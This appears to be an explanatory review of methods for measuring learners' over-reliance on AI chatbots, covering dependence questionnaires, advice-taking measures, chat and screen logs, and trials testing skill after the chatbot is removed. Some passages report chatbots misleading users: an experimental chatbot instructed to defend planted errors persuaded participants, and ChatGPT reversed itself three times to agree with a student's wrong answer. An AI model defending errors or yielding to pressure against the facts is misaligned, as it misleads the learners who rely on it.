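Omar is much more dependent than Nora on LLM-D12, but on AIDep-22 his dependence is low and hers is moderate. Both results are reasonable, since LLM-D12 is mostly about decisions and AIDep-22 is mostly about study tasks. However, a researcher who reported only "AI dependence" would rank the two people in opposite orders depending on the scale used.

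Nora's score is also accurate only if she knows her own habits. If she mistakenly believes that she usually tries a formula herself first, she might answer 2 instead of 5 to the two statements about that. Her cognitive average would then fall from 3.6 to 2.4, moving her from the high band to the low one with no change in her behaviour.

### What the questions ask about

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 studies of problematic AI use found in a July 2025 search. Twenty of the studies sampled college or university students. Of the 37, 17 came from China. Almost all were surveys, and only one used an observation rubric, a form for scoring observed behaviour.

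The reviewers compared each study's aim with what its questions measured, sorting both into three strands: addiction or compulsive use, cognitive over-reliance, and emotional dependence. Cognitive over-reliance, which here means replacing one's own thinking and skills with AI, matters most for learning. Seven of the studies they classified aimed to investigate it, but only two used questions that mainly measured it. Three used questions about addiction or compulsive use instead, so their scores may reflect how hard students find it to stop using AI rather than whether they let it think for them. The other two used questions that mixed the strands or that the reviewers could not classify.

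This sorting needed judgement, and Dagnino and colleagues accept that others might do it differently, but some of their examples are hard to dispute. In a 2025 study of AI dependence in learning, Long and colleagues combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information" into one score. The first statement is about control, the second is about attachment, and the third may only mean that the learner finds ChatGPT useful. In another study, Morales-García and colleagues used a dependence scale that included questions about AI anxiety and then examined how dependence related to AI anxiety, so some correlation was almost guaranteed.

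The mismatch arises partly because researchers have adapted scales designed for social media, smartphones and computers. One group included seven items from a fast-food addiction scale. The five-question scale in *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* derives from the Smartphone Addiction Scale and includes "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence". That kind of question suits a device that people carry all day, but it reveals little about whether a learner attempts a problem before asking for the answer.

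A scale can also change between studies. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* used all 22 items of AIDep-22 and reproduced its four factors, with an alpha of 0.93. *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students* used only nine items and defined what they measured as perceived cognitive and functional reliance, although they still covered anxiety without AI and difficulty cutting down on its use. The two studies' scores aren't interchangeable, even though both report "AI dependence" and use items from the same scale.

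### Heavy use or a disorder

At least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction" follow the criteria for substance use disorder. In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) object to this on principle. They argue that nobody should call a behaviour addictive without convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and impaired functioning, and that research on chatbots has not provided such evidence. They warn that the label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

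The objection is strong for learners. A student whose essay is due in an hour has good reason to feel anxious when the chatbot goes down, as they would if their laptop crashed. On AIDep-22, students also score higher for dependence if they feel calm when AI helps them study or use its functions to learn more efficiently. Dagnino and colleagues likewise argue that much "AI dependence" may be sensible delegation, and that use becomes a problem when it brings real impairment, loss of control or distress.

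The researchers who developed the four criticised scales do not appear to have published a direct reply, but developers of other scales have taken positions on the same issue. Yankouskaya and colleagues largely agree with the critics. They write that clinical criteria risk treating adaptive behaviour as a disorder and that a dependent user is not necessarily functioning badly. This view seems to conflict with their own definition of instrumental dependence as a form of "overreliance".

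Wu and colleagues keep part of the addiction model. They treat loss of control as a separate dimension because a student can use AI intensively for a project without being dependent. The total score partly obscures this distinction, since a student who strongly disagrees with all six statements about loss of control can still reach the high band by averaging about 4.4 on the other 16 statements.

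Some people may nevertheless have a real problem. The University of British Columbia's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes research, presented at a conference on human-computer interaction that year, which found that some people develop addictive patterns of chatbot use that affect their daily lives. Such cases would justify looking for addiction in people who show signs of harm, but not using the same questions to estimate how many ordinary learners depend too much on chatbots.

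Scales modeled on addiction can also underestimate a learner's dependence. Nora still cannot write a formula, but she can stop using the chatbot whenever she likes and feels no craving, so a scale based on withdrawal and failed attempts to cut down would give her a very low score.

### When cause and effect are both self-reported

Researchers often put scale scores into statistical models of how one factor affects another. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), by Choudhuri and colleagues, does this with survey data from 299 STEM students. Its model has paths from students' trust in generative AI to their routine use of it, and from both trust and use to three habits in their coursework: reflection, the need to understand, and critical thinking. The quarter of students who reported the most use also reported the lowest levels of all three habits.

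The method, structural equation modelling, estimates all the paths together. It tests whether the answers are compatible with the researchers' account and estimates how strong each link would be if that account were right, but it cannot establish which variable affects which. In the simplest case, with two variables on a standard scale, the strength of the path equals their correlation, so it is the same in either direction. Using AI a lot may lead students to reflect less, or students who already disliked reflecting may have taken to AI more eagerly.

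Students may also differ in how harshly they judge themselves. A strict student may report both heavy use and shallow thinking, while a more forgiving one with the same habits reports neither. If enough students differ in this way, reported use and critical thinking will correlate even if one has no effect on the other. The model also can't show that anyone's critical thinking got worse, because the students only described their thinking. To find out, researchers would need to test the same students over time, or randomly assign some of them to use AI less.

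### Checking scores against something else

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, compared existing dependence scales with people's own judgment of whether they were dependent. In summer 2025 they questioned 290 people in the United States, aged 18 to 25, who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots, but they did not score as dependent when answering items from those scales.

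The respondents' own descriptions suggest a reason, because they understood dependence as a combination of constant use, efficiency and delegation, whereas many scales cover mood and craving. Among the 74, the median answer was 5 out of 5 for using chatbots to make life easier, but only 2 for using them to manage feelings. Either the scales fail to measure a kind of dependence that these people recognised in themselves, or the people used the word loosely. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right, because both sides of it are self-reports.

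Questionnaires are even less suited to measuring over-reliance when it means accepting a chatbot's errors. Valland and Urban, in *Generative AI Use Patterns and Metacognitive Outcomes in University Students*, surveyed 269 students, mainly in Austria, North Macedonia and Hungary, and included questions about automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of a machine's advice. In their preliminary results, students reported few errors of commission (acting on wrong advice). The researchers consider this consistent with students evaluating AI output critically. But students can't report errors they didn't notice, so the least critical students could report the fewest.

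Researchers need to compare questionnaire scores with behaviour. Some have compared them with time spent using chatbots. Milton and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fang and colleagues in which longer use predicted more emotional dependence and more problematic use. But hours of use do not show whether a learner checked the answers or could have managed alone. No published study seems to have tested whether people with high scores on LLM-D12 or AIDep-22 accept more wrong answers, hand over more of their work (as measured from conversation logs), or do worse without the chatbot. Interaction logs would reduce the reliance on participants' memory, and Dagnino and colleagues recommend that future studies add them, including how often people send prompts and how long their sessions last.

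## Measuring reliance from what learners do

The simplest way to measure reliance without asking people about it is to give them advice and count how often they take it. A high count does not show over-reliance, because most of the advice may be good. To find out whether people can tell good advice from bad, a researcher needs to know what they would have answered alone. Researchers can collect that answer first in an experiment, but people teaching themselves rarely write one down before they ask a chatbot.

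### Answers before and after advice

The agreement rate is the share of a person's final answers that match the chatbot's. People can match the chatbot because they had already thought of the same answer, so many experiments ask for an answer before showing the advice and again afterwards.

When the answers are numbers, researchers can use the two answers to calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

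Psychologists including Nigel Harvey, Ilan Fischer and Ilan Yaniv developed measures like this from the late 1990s onwards to study how people use one another's advice. Suppose Nora, the choir treasurer, guesses that hiring a hall will cost £2,000 next year. The chatbot suggests £3,000, and she settles on £2,800. She has moved £800 of the £1,000 between her guess and the chatbot's, so her weight of advice is 800 / 1,000 = 0.8. It would be 0 if she had kept her own figure and 1 if she had adopted the chatbot's. The weight is 0.8 whether the hall turns out to cost £3,000, which would make moving so far sensible, or £2,000, which would make it a mistake.

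For questions with a right answer, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that take the truth into account:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Someone who could always tell right advice from wrong would score 1 on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A low score for relative AI reliance means a person rejects help they need. A low score for relative self-reliance means they give up right answers for wrong ones, which is over-reliance in the sense of accepting errors.

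### A quiz of 40 questions

Suppose Nora takes a 40-question true-or-false quiz about spreadsheets. She answers every question alone, then sees the chatbot's answer to each and may change her own. The chatbot is right on 32 questions and wrong on eight.

| Nora's first answer | Chatbot's answer | Questions | What Nora does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 20 | Keeps all 20 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | Corrects 9, keeps 3 |
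| Right | Wrong | 5 | Keeps 2, gives up 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Keeps all 3 |

The learner's relative AI reliance is 9/12 = 0.75, so she usually accepts the chatbot's correction when she is wrong and it is right. Her relative self-reliance is 2/5 = 0.40, so when she is right and the chatbot is wrong, she usually switches to its answer.

Her agreement rate is (20 + 9 + 3 + 3) / 40 = 87.5%. Suppose Omar gives the same first answers and sees the same advice, but corrects all 12 mistakes for which the chatbot gives the right answer and keeps all five right answers that it contradicts. His agreement rate is (20 + 12 + 0 + 3) / 40, which is also 87.5%, but he scores 1 on both of the other measures and ends with 37 right answers to Nora's 31. Their agreement rates are equal because the three right answers that Nora gave up count the same as the three extra mistakes that Omar corrected. The rate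 also includes 23 questions on which both learners had already given the same answer as the chatbot before seeing its advice.

Test scores can mislead too, because anyone who knows less than the chatbot can raise their score by accepting all its answers, including the wrong ones. Nora got 25 answers right on her own and 31 when she chose which advice to follow. If she had copied the chatbot every time, she would have got 32, but her relative self-reliance would have been zero.

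The figure of 0.40 is also very imprecise because it depends on only five questions. If Nora had kept one more answer, it would have been 0.60. With a chatbot that was wrong only once in 100 questions, she would need to answer about 800 to produce another five cases like these, which is the main practical reason researchers plant errors instead of waiting for them.

Both of Schemmer's measures require learners to give a first answer of their own. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, a field study of students who used ChatGPT during quizzes, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) argue that this requirement makes little sense for learners who consult a chatbot because they do not yet have an answer. Requiring one would also change their behavior, since some would solve problems they would otherwise have handed to the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues also note that an LLM's output can be partly correct.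 If a chatbot gives Nora the right function with the wrong column, it is unclear whether to count the advice as right or wrong.

These measures also don't detect lost practice, since Nora's nine corrections count as good reliance even if she just changed "true" to "false" without understanding why.

### Clicks, keystrokes and planted errors

Final answers show whether people accepted an error, but not how they came to accept it. Liu and colleagues, who planted errors in a chatbot's replies, therefore also recorded what their 77 participants did on screen. The participants came from two universities and were 22 years old on average. They worked in a web browser with the task on one side and a GPT-4 chatbot on the other, while a browser extension logged their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. They had 15 minutes for each attempt at these tasks:

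- They ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot gave a plausible but wrong ranking.
- They summarised a 700-word article about sneezing. The chatbot's version contained 11 planted errors.
- They planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot had 20 planted errors to offer, such as wrong admission prices.

If participants questioned an error, the chatbot defended it.

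For the summary and trip tasks, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in a participant's work. For the ranking task, it was how much worse a participant did with the chatbot than without it, rescaled so that the smallest difference in the sample became 0 and the largest became 1. A ranking score of 0.5 is therefore the midpoint between those two differences, and doesn't mean that someone accepted half the bad advice. The advice still made participants' rankings significantly worse than those they produced alone.

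The researchers then cut the logs into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar ones. They found 154 groups, of which 54 passed checks on data they had set aside. Only 18 of those had significantly high or low over-reliance, so most of the recurring behaviour did not indicate whether people were accepting errors. The researchers describe five patterns.

| Behaviour | Task | High over-reliance | Low over-reliance |
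| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards |
| Reading the task first | Summary, trip | Did not appear | Scrolling through the task page at the start |
| Looking back at the chatbot | Ranking | A glance at the chatbot for each item | One reading of the reply, then ranking alone |
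| Editing | Summary | Fast scrolling, then pasting a long block | Small changes at precise points in the text |
| Hesitating before a prompt | Ranking | A long pause, then typing and deleting in the chat window | Did not appear |

Most of these patterns are what one would expect, but the hesitation is surprising. The nine participants who showed it seem to have doubted the chatbot's ranking and asked it about the items they disagreed on. One objected that there is no air on the moon. Another participant reported discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me". A researcher who treated follow-up questions as a sign of critical thinking would have judged these people careful, even though they took their doubts to the same chatbot that had made the error. Learners who use LLMs to verify information, as many in the German survey did, might run the same risk. However, Liu and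 colleagues had instructed their chatbot never to back down, which probably made it more persuasive than one that sometimes admits a mistake.

The size of these effects is unknown, because Liu and colleagues report which groups of behaviour differed significantly in over-reliance, but not how many more errors a frequent paster accepted than an infrequent one. The significance tests are also weaker evidence than they look. A new stretch of log began every second, so two neighbouring 60-second stretches shared 59 seconds of the same person's behaviour. Tests that compare these stretches can make a few dozen people look like a much larger sample. The researchers say they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance, and they suggest using the patterns as soft triggers for help, such as highlighting names and numbers in pasted text.

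### What participants said they had done

After each task, participants explained in two sentences how they had reached their answer and how they had used the chatbot's information. Liu and colleagues could then compare these explanations with what participants had done minutes earlier.

The quoted accounts fit the logs well, and some are frank. One participant with high over-reliance gave the article to the chatbot, asked for a summary and, after "a rough review", judged it "basically consistent with the article". This description of the method is believable, but the judgement was too generous, because a high over-reliance score meant that many planted errors were still in the text. People may know that they only skimmed something without knowing what they missed.

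The quotations do not show how common this is, because Liu and colleagues do not report how often accounts and logs agreed, and they mainly quote accounts that support their reading of the behaviour. They also found that some accounts were vague, or described feelings about the chatbot more than what the person did. They had considered asking participants to think aloud while they worked, but in pilot tests people stopped talking when left unsupervised, and supervision made the work feel more demanding.

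One participant in the paper showed high over-reliance when ranking items for survival on the moon, keeping most of the chatbot's order. In the summary task, the same person showed low over-reliance and described adjusting the chatbot's text to fit their own understanding of the article. The difference makes sense, since they could check the summary against the article, while few people know much about surviving on the moon. If over-reliance varies this much between tasks, a single dependence score can describe a person badly even when they answer every question honestly.

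### How students ask and what they do with the reply

Unlike the participants in that experiment, the students studied in *RelianceScope* (Jin, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) needed to learn something. They were undergraduates on a web programming course who spent 20 minutes building a to-do list application as part of an assignment, with a chatbot beside the code editor. The researchers analysed 79 chat logs, containing 1,362 messages, together with records of how the students edited their code. They divided the logs into 427 segments, each about one piece of knowledge, and classified how students requested help and how they used the reply.

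| Mode | Asking for help | Using the reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passive | Pasting in the task instructions | Copying the code, or reading the reply and moving on |
| Active | Asking about a specific error or concept | Adapting the code, or asking what part of it means |
| Constructive | Asking for a hint or an example instead of the answer | Writing one's own code from an explanation |

Combining the three ways of asking with the three ways of using a reply gives nine patterns. The most common by far, passive asking followed by passive use of the reply, accounted for 44% of segments. In 46 segments, students pasted the instructions into the chatbot and then pasted its code into the editor. The 44% may be an underestimate, because the researchers were supposed to record the less passive mode when a segment showed signs of more than one.

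However, in 46% of segments, students asked in one mode and used the reply in another. One student repeatedly pasted the instructions into the chat but then wrote the code independently. Anyone who read only the messages would have thought the student was skipping the practice, but the editing record showed otherwise. More active requests tended to go with more active use of replies, but the link was weak (0.09 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one).

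How students use a reply is also harder to judge than how they ask. In their last round of coding, the researchers agreed on 84% of requests but only 72% of uses. Part of the difficulty is that a student who reads an explanation, understands it and moves on leaves the same record as one who skims it, and both count as passive.

Jin and colleagues also asked students to rate their confidence, motivation and metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking) before the activity. None of these ratings was significantly associated with how actively the students asked for help or used replies. Afterwards, only two of 91 students said they had no particular strategy for using the chatbot, and most said they were cautious and limited their reliance.

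The students could have been as cautious as they said and still produced the 44%, since a student can limit their use to three questions and ask all three passively. Jin and colleagues do not report comparing each student's stated strategy with that student's log. Some students also wanted to ask better questions but did not know how. Seventeen had trouble working out what to ask or how to ask it, and several found that the chatbot gave away more of the answer than they wanted. Passive questions may therefore partly reflect a lack of skill in asking for less help, and not only a willingness to let the chatbot do the work.

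### Following right and wrong advice in class

Zheng and colleagues studied naturally occurring errors. In autumn 2023, they replaced human learning partners with ChatGPT for 30 minutes in small-group sessions at a US university. They assigned it to 216 students, of whom 182 used it on at least one quiz problem, in subjects from physics to economics. This produced 315 conversations, each between one student and ChatGPT about one problem.

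Because the students gave no first answers, the researchers instead asked of each conversation whether ChatGPT was right, whether it addressed what the student had asked, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was right. Teaching assistants graded the final answers, and GPT-4o judged the rest. Counting the conversations in each resulting category shows how often students followed each kind of help.

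| ChatGPT's help | Conversations | Students followed it | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right and relevant | 212 | 131 | 62% |
| Right but irrelevant | 47 | 2 | 4% |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 | 54% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that reliance was low and that students did not over-rely on ChatGPT. The first conclusion is reasonable, because students followed ChatGPT in only about half of the conversations, and nearly half of those who tried it used it for just one problem.

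The second conclusion is much weaker. It depends partly on comparing counts. Students ignored right and relevant help and got the problem wrong in 46 conversations, but followed wrong help to a wrong answer in only 13. However, they had many more opportunities to make the first mistake, since ChatGPT was right and relevant in 212 conversations and wrong in 56. The rates of the two mistakes were almost equal, at 22% and 23%. The students clearly recognised irrelevant help, but they followed wrong help nearly as often as right help (54% and 62%), and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

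Even so, 54% is probably too high an estimate of how often the students accepted errors. In 17 of the 30 conversations in which they followed wrong help, they still got the problem right. GPT-4o had to label ChatGPT's help as wrong if any message contained a factual error or if ChatGPT contradicted itself, so a student could follow only the correct part and still be counted as following wrong help. Some of the labels are also mistaken. GPT-4o agreed with human experts more than 85% of the time, but the researchers checked this on fewer than 30 conversations.

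Even people can find it difficult to decide whether someone followed advice. In one of the paper's examples, two students asked how heat and entropy are related and received the same correct formula, heat divided by temperature. One divided by 293 and got the right answer, but the other divided by 20, apparently forgetting to convert from Celsius to kelvin, and got it wrong. The paper classifies the second student as having followed correct advice, but in the explanation beside the conversation it says the student did not follow it.

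The largest category, with 66 conversations, was right advice followed by a wrong final answer. It fits neither kind of over-reliance, because these students accepted no error from ChatGPT and still had to do the part of the work that they got wrong.

Students who spent longer on a conversation were more likely to follow ChatGPT, so time spent was a poor sign of caution. Students whose prompts closely resembled the quiz question were also more likely to follow it. The best statistical models used these and other features of the conversations to predict whether a student followed ChatGPT, and were correct in 78% of test cases, compared with 52% for always guessing "yes". However, the models did not distinguish between following right and wrong advice, so they cannot identify over-reliance.

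These students also used ChatGPT early on, when many had little experience with it, and it replaced human partners they knew and trusted. Their low reliance is weak evidence of how much learners rely on chatbots in 2026, after three more years to form habits and with chatbots that make fewer mistakes.

### Undergraduates' everyday conversations

Whole chat histories are the logs that come closest to everyday learning. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at a US university, with 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. Since the students donated existing records, they had written most of the messages without knowing that a researcher would read them.

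The students asked about code, probability and antisemitism in history, but also about nerve pain, cover letters, recipes and a week in Tokyo. They asked most often for information, and next most often for content such as essays, code and emails. Students also used ChatGPT to check their own reasoning, for instance by asking whether an interpretation of a statistical result was correct.

Ammari and colleagues use "reliance" to mean continued or increasing use, which is not the same as acting on what the chatbot produces. The number of times ChatGPT apologised to a student in one week was the strongest predictor of how much that student used it the next. The researchers suggest that students find it rewarding when a failed exchange is put right. They acknowledge that a busy period of coursework might also explain the pattern, by producing both more errors to apologise for and more use the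 following week. Heavy users can still catch mistakes. Many of the apologies came after a student had objected to something, and one student, told that the mean of some scores was 11, asked whether it was actually 12.167, which was correct.

But the logs mostly show the mistakes that students caught. If a student accepted a wrong answer without comment, researchers can't distinguish it from a right one unless they check every reply. Chat histories also don't show what students did with the replies. A student who asked for a paragraph on *Frankenstein* might have handed it in unchanged, rewritten it from scratch or not used it at all. Jin and colleagues could see which code their students pasted, but Ammari and colleagues had no such record.

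Relative self-reliance assumes that the advice stays fixed while the person decides what to do with it. But in a conversation, people can talk a chatbot into agreeing with them and then rely on its agreement. In one conversation of 141 turns, a student kept pressing ChatGPT about a question on null hypotheses until it had reversed itself three times and settled on the wrong answer the student had already chosen.

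### Why behaviour can mislead

Planted errors are much more frequent than real ones. Even in 2023, ChatGPT made an error in only 18% of the quiz conversations, whereas participants in the sneezing task faced 11 errors in the summary of one short article. It's hard to know whether experiments make people look more or less reliant than they are. Someone who notices three errors in ten minutes may become more suspicious than they would be at home, so an experiment could underestimate how readily people accept a rare mistake. On the other hand, Liu and colleagues told participants to use the chatbot, warned them that they might lose some of their pay if they did not take the work seriously, and made the tasks hard enough that they would need its help to finish in time, all of which encourages people to accept what it gives them. The share of planted errors that people accept is useful for comparing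 participants within an experiment, but it is not an estimate of how many errors they accept in ordinary life.

Laboratory tasks also give participants no reason to learn. Someone paid $25 for an afternoon's tasks loses nothing by pasting in an itinerary for a trip they will never take. They would have a reason to check the admission prices if they were going to Copenhagen, and a reason to write a summary themselves if they were learning how. Researchers therefore can't tell from a log of someone pasting six times a minute whether that person is sensibly finishing a chore or going about learning a skill badly.

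A log from one tool leaves out what people do elsewhere. Jin and colleagues dropped 11 chat logs because the students had pasted in code from another source, presumably a general-purpose chatbot. That was reasonable, since the course chatbot's logs didn't show how the students got the code. But those students may have been among the most reliant in the class, in which case leaving them out made the class look more independent than it was. The course chatbot also had instructions not to give a whole answer at once, so students who wanted one had a reason to go elsewhere. The donated ChatGPT histories cover many more subjects, but they also leave out help from other chatbots, search engines and friends. Someone who uses ChatGPT less over time may have become more independent or may have switched to Gemini.

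Finally, researchers cannot tell from a log of someone's questions what that person already knew. If Nora pastes a formula that totals a column, she may be avoiding something she has never learned or saving a minute on something she knows well. Jin and colleagues dealt with this better than most by giving students a ten-question test before the activity, with one question for each piece of knowledge. Nearly half of the segments about the core material concerned something the student already knew, according to the test. Students behaved much the same whether they knew the material or not, which suggests they were not saving their effort for what they still had to learn.

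But one multiple-choice question is a rough measure of knowledge, and a student who recognises the right line of code among several may be unable to write it. When students answered the same questions again after the activity, their average score was nine out of ten, so the questions were too easy to show which ways of using the chatbot had helped. To find out whether Nora could have written the formula she pasted, someone would have to ask her to write it on a blank sheet without the chatbot.

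## Testing learners after the chatbot is taken away

Giving Nora a blank sheet would show whether she can write a formula. If she couldn't, it would not show whether the chatbot was the cause, because nobody knows how well she would have done after a month without it. To estimate a chatbot's effect, researchers randomly assign people to practise with or without one, then give everyone the same test without it.

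### What a lower score means

Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in ability, motivation and anything else learners bring to the practice. If the chatbot group then does worse on the unaided test by more than chance would explain, having the chatbot caused the gap. Researchers can't establish this from surveys or conversation logs, because heavy users may have been weaker or less interested to begin with.

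Suppose that 200 people who have never written a spreadsheet formula spend an hour practising, half with a chatbot and half without. They then all take a ten-question test without the chatbot. The chatbot group averages five right answers and the other group six. The chatbot group may have learned less, or may have learned just as much but tried less hard on the test, perhaps because they had got used to quick answers. Researchers can't tell which from the scores alone, so some also count how often people give up on a question.

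A lower score on a test taken without the chatbot does not show dependence, which is a lasting state. If the test comes minutes after practice, the gap in scores might close overnight or after another hour of work without the chatbot. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several such trials and concludes that they do not by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

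Researchers randomly assign who gets a chatbot, but learners still choose how to use it. Those who asked for answers may have differed from the start from those who asked for hints, so comparing the two groups has the same weakness as a survey.

### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such trials with 1,222 people in the United States. (This is a different team from the one that planted errors in a chatbot's replies.) During practice, half the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and get a correct answer at once. The sidebar disappeared for the last three questions. Each session lasted about 15 minutes.

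In two of the trials, participants did fraction problems, starting with single sums and working up to three-step calculations. In the third, they read pairs of short texts and chose how one author would respond to the other. Participants could skip questions, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved: chatbot group | Solved: no chatbot | Skipped: chatbot group | Skipped: no chatbot |
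| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had practised with the chatbot solved fewer test questions in all three trials, by 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). They also skipped more questions, although the difference in the second trial could easily be due to chance.

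The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers left out people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but those with a chatbot could reach three by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 26% of the group without a chatbot and only 3% of the group with one, so the comparison group lost many of its weakest members. Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and gave everyone in the second trial a short pretest instead. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared before the test, so that both groups lost something from their screens. The gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to six.

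On a three-question test, a six-point gap means roughly one more unsolved question for every six people. One of the three questions had also appeared during practice, when people without the chatbot tried to work it out and people with it may have only copied the answer. Part of the gap may therefore come from remembering that one problem.

Skipped questions counted as unsolved. In both fraction trials, the difference in skipping was about half as large as the difference in solving, so up to half of the gap in solving may come from skipped questions rather than failed attempts. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder, but they did not test this explanation. Participants were also paid a flat fee even if they gave up, so they had little reason to keep trying.

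### Asking for answers or for hints

After the second trial, people in the chatbot group reported how they had used it.

| Use of the chatbot | People | Solved | Skipped | Change in solving since pretest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| None available | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

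After the chatbot was taken away, people who had asked it for answers did worst. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as people who had no chatbot, so the hints seem to have neither harmed nor clearly helped them.

The 37 people who ignored the chatbot practised without its help, just as the comparison group did, yet they scored 12 points higher. The chatbot can hardly have caused that difference. These participants were probably better at fractions or more motivated, which a pretest of three easy problems did not detect. If strong participants tended to ignore the chatbot, weak or bored ones probably tended to ask it for answers, and they would have scored lower anyway. Their 11-point fall since the pretest does not show that they lost skill, because the pretest had only one-step problems and the final test had harder ones.

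Researchers can better estimate the effect of asking for help by varying how easy it is to ask. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people could request help at a higher or lower cost. People asked for more help when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once help was removed. The cost explains why some people asked more often, but the link between asking and lower scores is still a correlation. The randomised notes in the fraction experiment by Maier and colleagues are better evidence, because chance decided who had a reason to ask for fewer answers.

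### Programmers learning a new library

Programmers often have to learn new tools, so they may care more about such a task than adults on a survey site care about fractions. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

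The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. (Shen and Tamkin put the difference at 17%, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27.) Each group had only 26 people, so by a rough calculation the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. Nobody knew Trio beforehand, so the result concerns failing to learn a skill rather than losing one. It also concerns understanding more than fluency, because the quiz involved explaining, reading and debugging code but not writing any.

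The largest gap was in debugging. The typical programmer without the assistant ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with it. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding Trio, and programmers had to work out what was wrong before they could go on. That is a plausible reason why those without the assistant learned more.

All 26 people who had the assistant completed the second task, compared with 22 of the 26 who didn't. But those with the assistant were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent several minutes writing questions.

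Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the assistant's users into six patterns. Twelve people had left much of the coding or debugging to the assistant, and the average quiz scores for their three patterns ranged from 24% to 39%. The other 12 had asked about concepts or wanted explanations along with the code, and their three averages ranged from 65% to 86%. Retyping the generated code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores.

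The two people with the highest average score, 86%, had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood. Four others had it write the code and asked nothing more, and they averaged 39%. The finished code alone might not show who had asked questions. But the groups were tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the scores are better used to suggest ideas for another trial than to estimate the effect of each habit.

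The pilot studies showed that participants in online trials may use AI when they aren't supposed to. On the first recruitment site, 35% of people in the group without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin switched to another site and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues used weaker safeguards: they asked people not to use other AI tools and required answers as fractions to discourage calculator use. Secret AI use during practice would make the two groups more alike and hide some of the harm, while secret use during the test could bias the result in either direction.

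### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

Trials that last an hour can't show what happens over a school year. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) is a much longer study of more than 26,000 Chinese pupils. Rogelberg (2026) covered it in *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%*. The pupils decided for themselves whether and when to start using AI, so the study was not a randomised trial.

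The data cover 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in one county in central China, for up to 30 months. The local education bureau supplied monthly closed-book exam scores, homework scores, and the time between opening and submitting each assignment. In June 2025 the pupils reported the month they first used generative AI. About 80% had used it by then.

Because they started in different months, the researchers could use a method called difference-in-differences. For each group of starters, they calculated:

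effect = (starters' score after − starters' score before) − (never-users' score after − never-users' score before)

Subtracting the change in never-users' scores removes the effect of anything that affected everybody, such as a hard exam. Six to ten months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and their exam scores were 20% lower, relative to the average score before adoption. Average time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45. Averaged over every month since adoption, exam scores were 13% lower.

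The calculation gives the effect of AI only if starters would otherwise have kept pace with never-users. Several findings support that assumption:

- Before adoption, the two groups had almost identical scores that moved in parallel.
- Pupils who reported up to an hour of AI use a week lost about 5%, while those who reported five hours or more lost 30%.
- The loss also appeared on county-wide exams, so it was not an effect of individual schools setting different papers.

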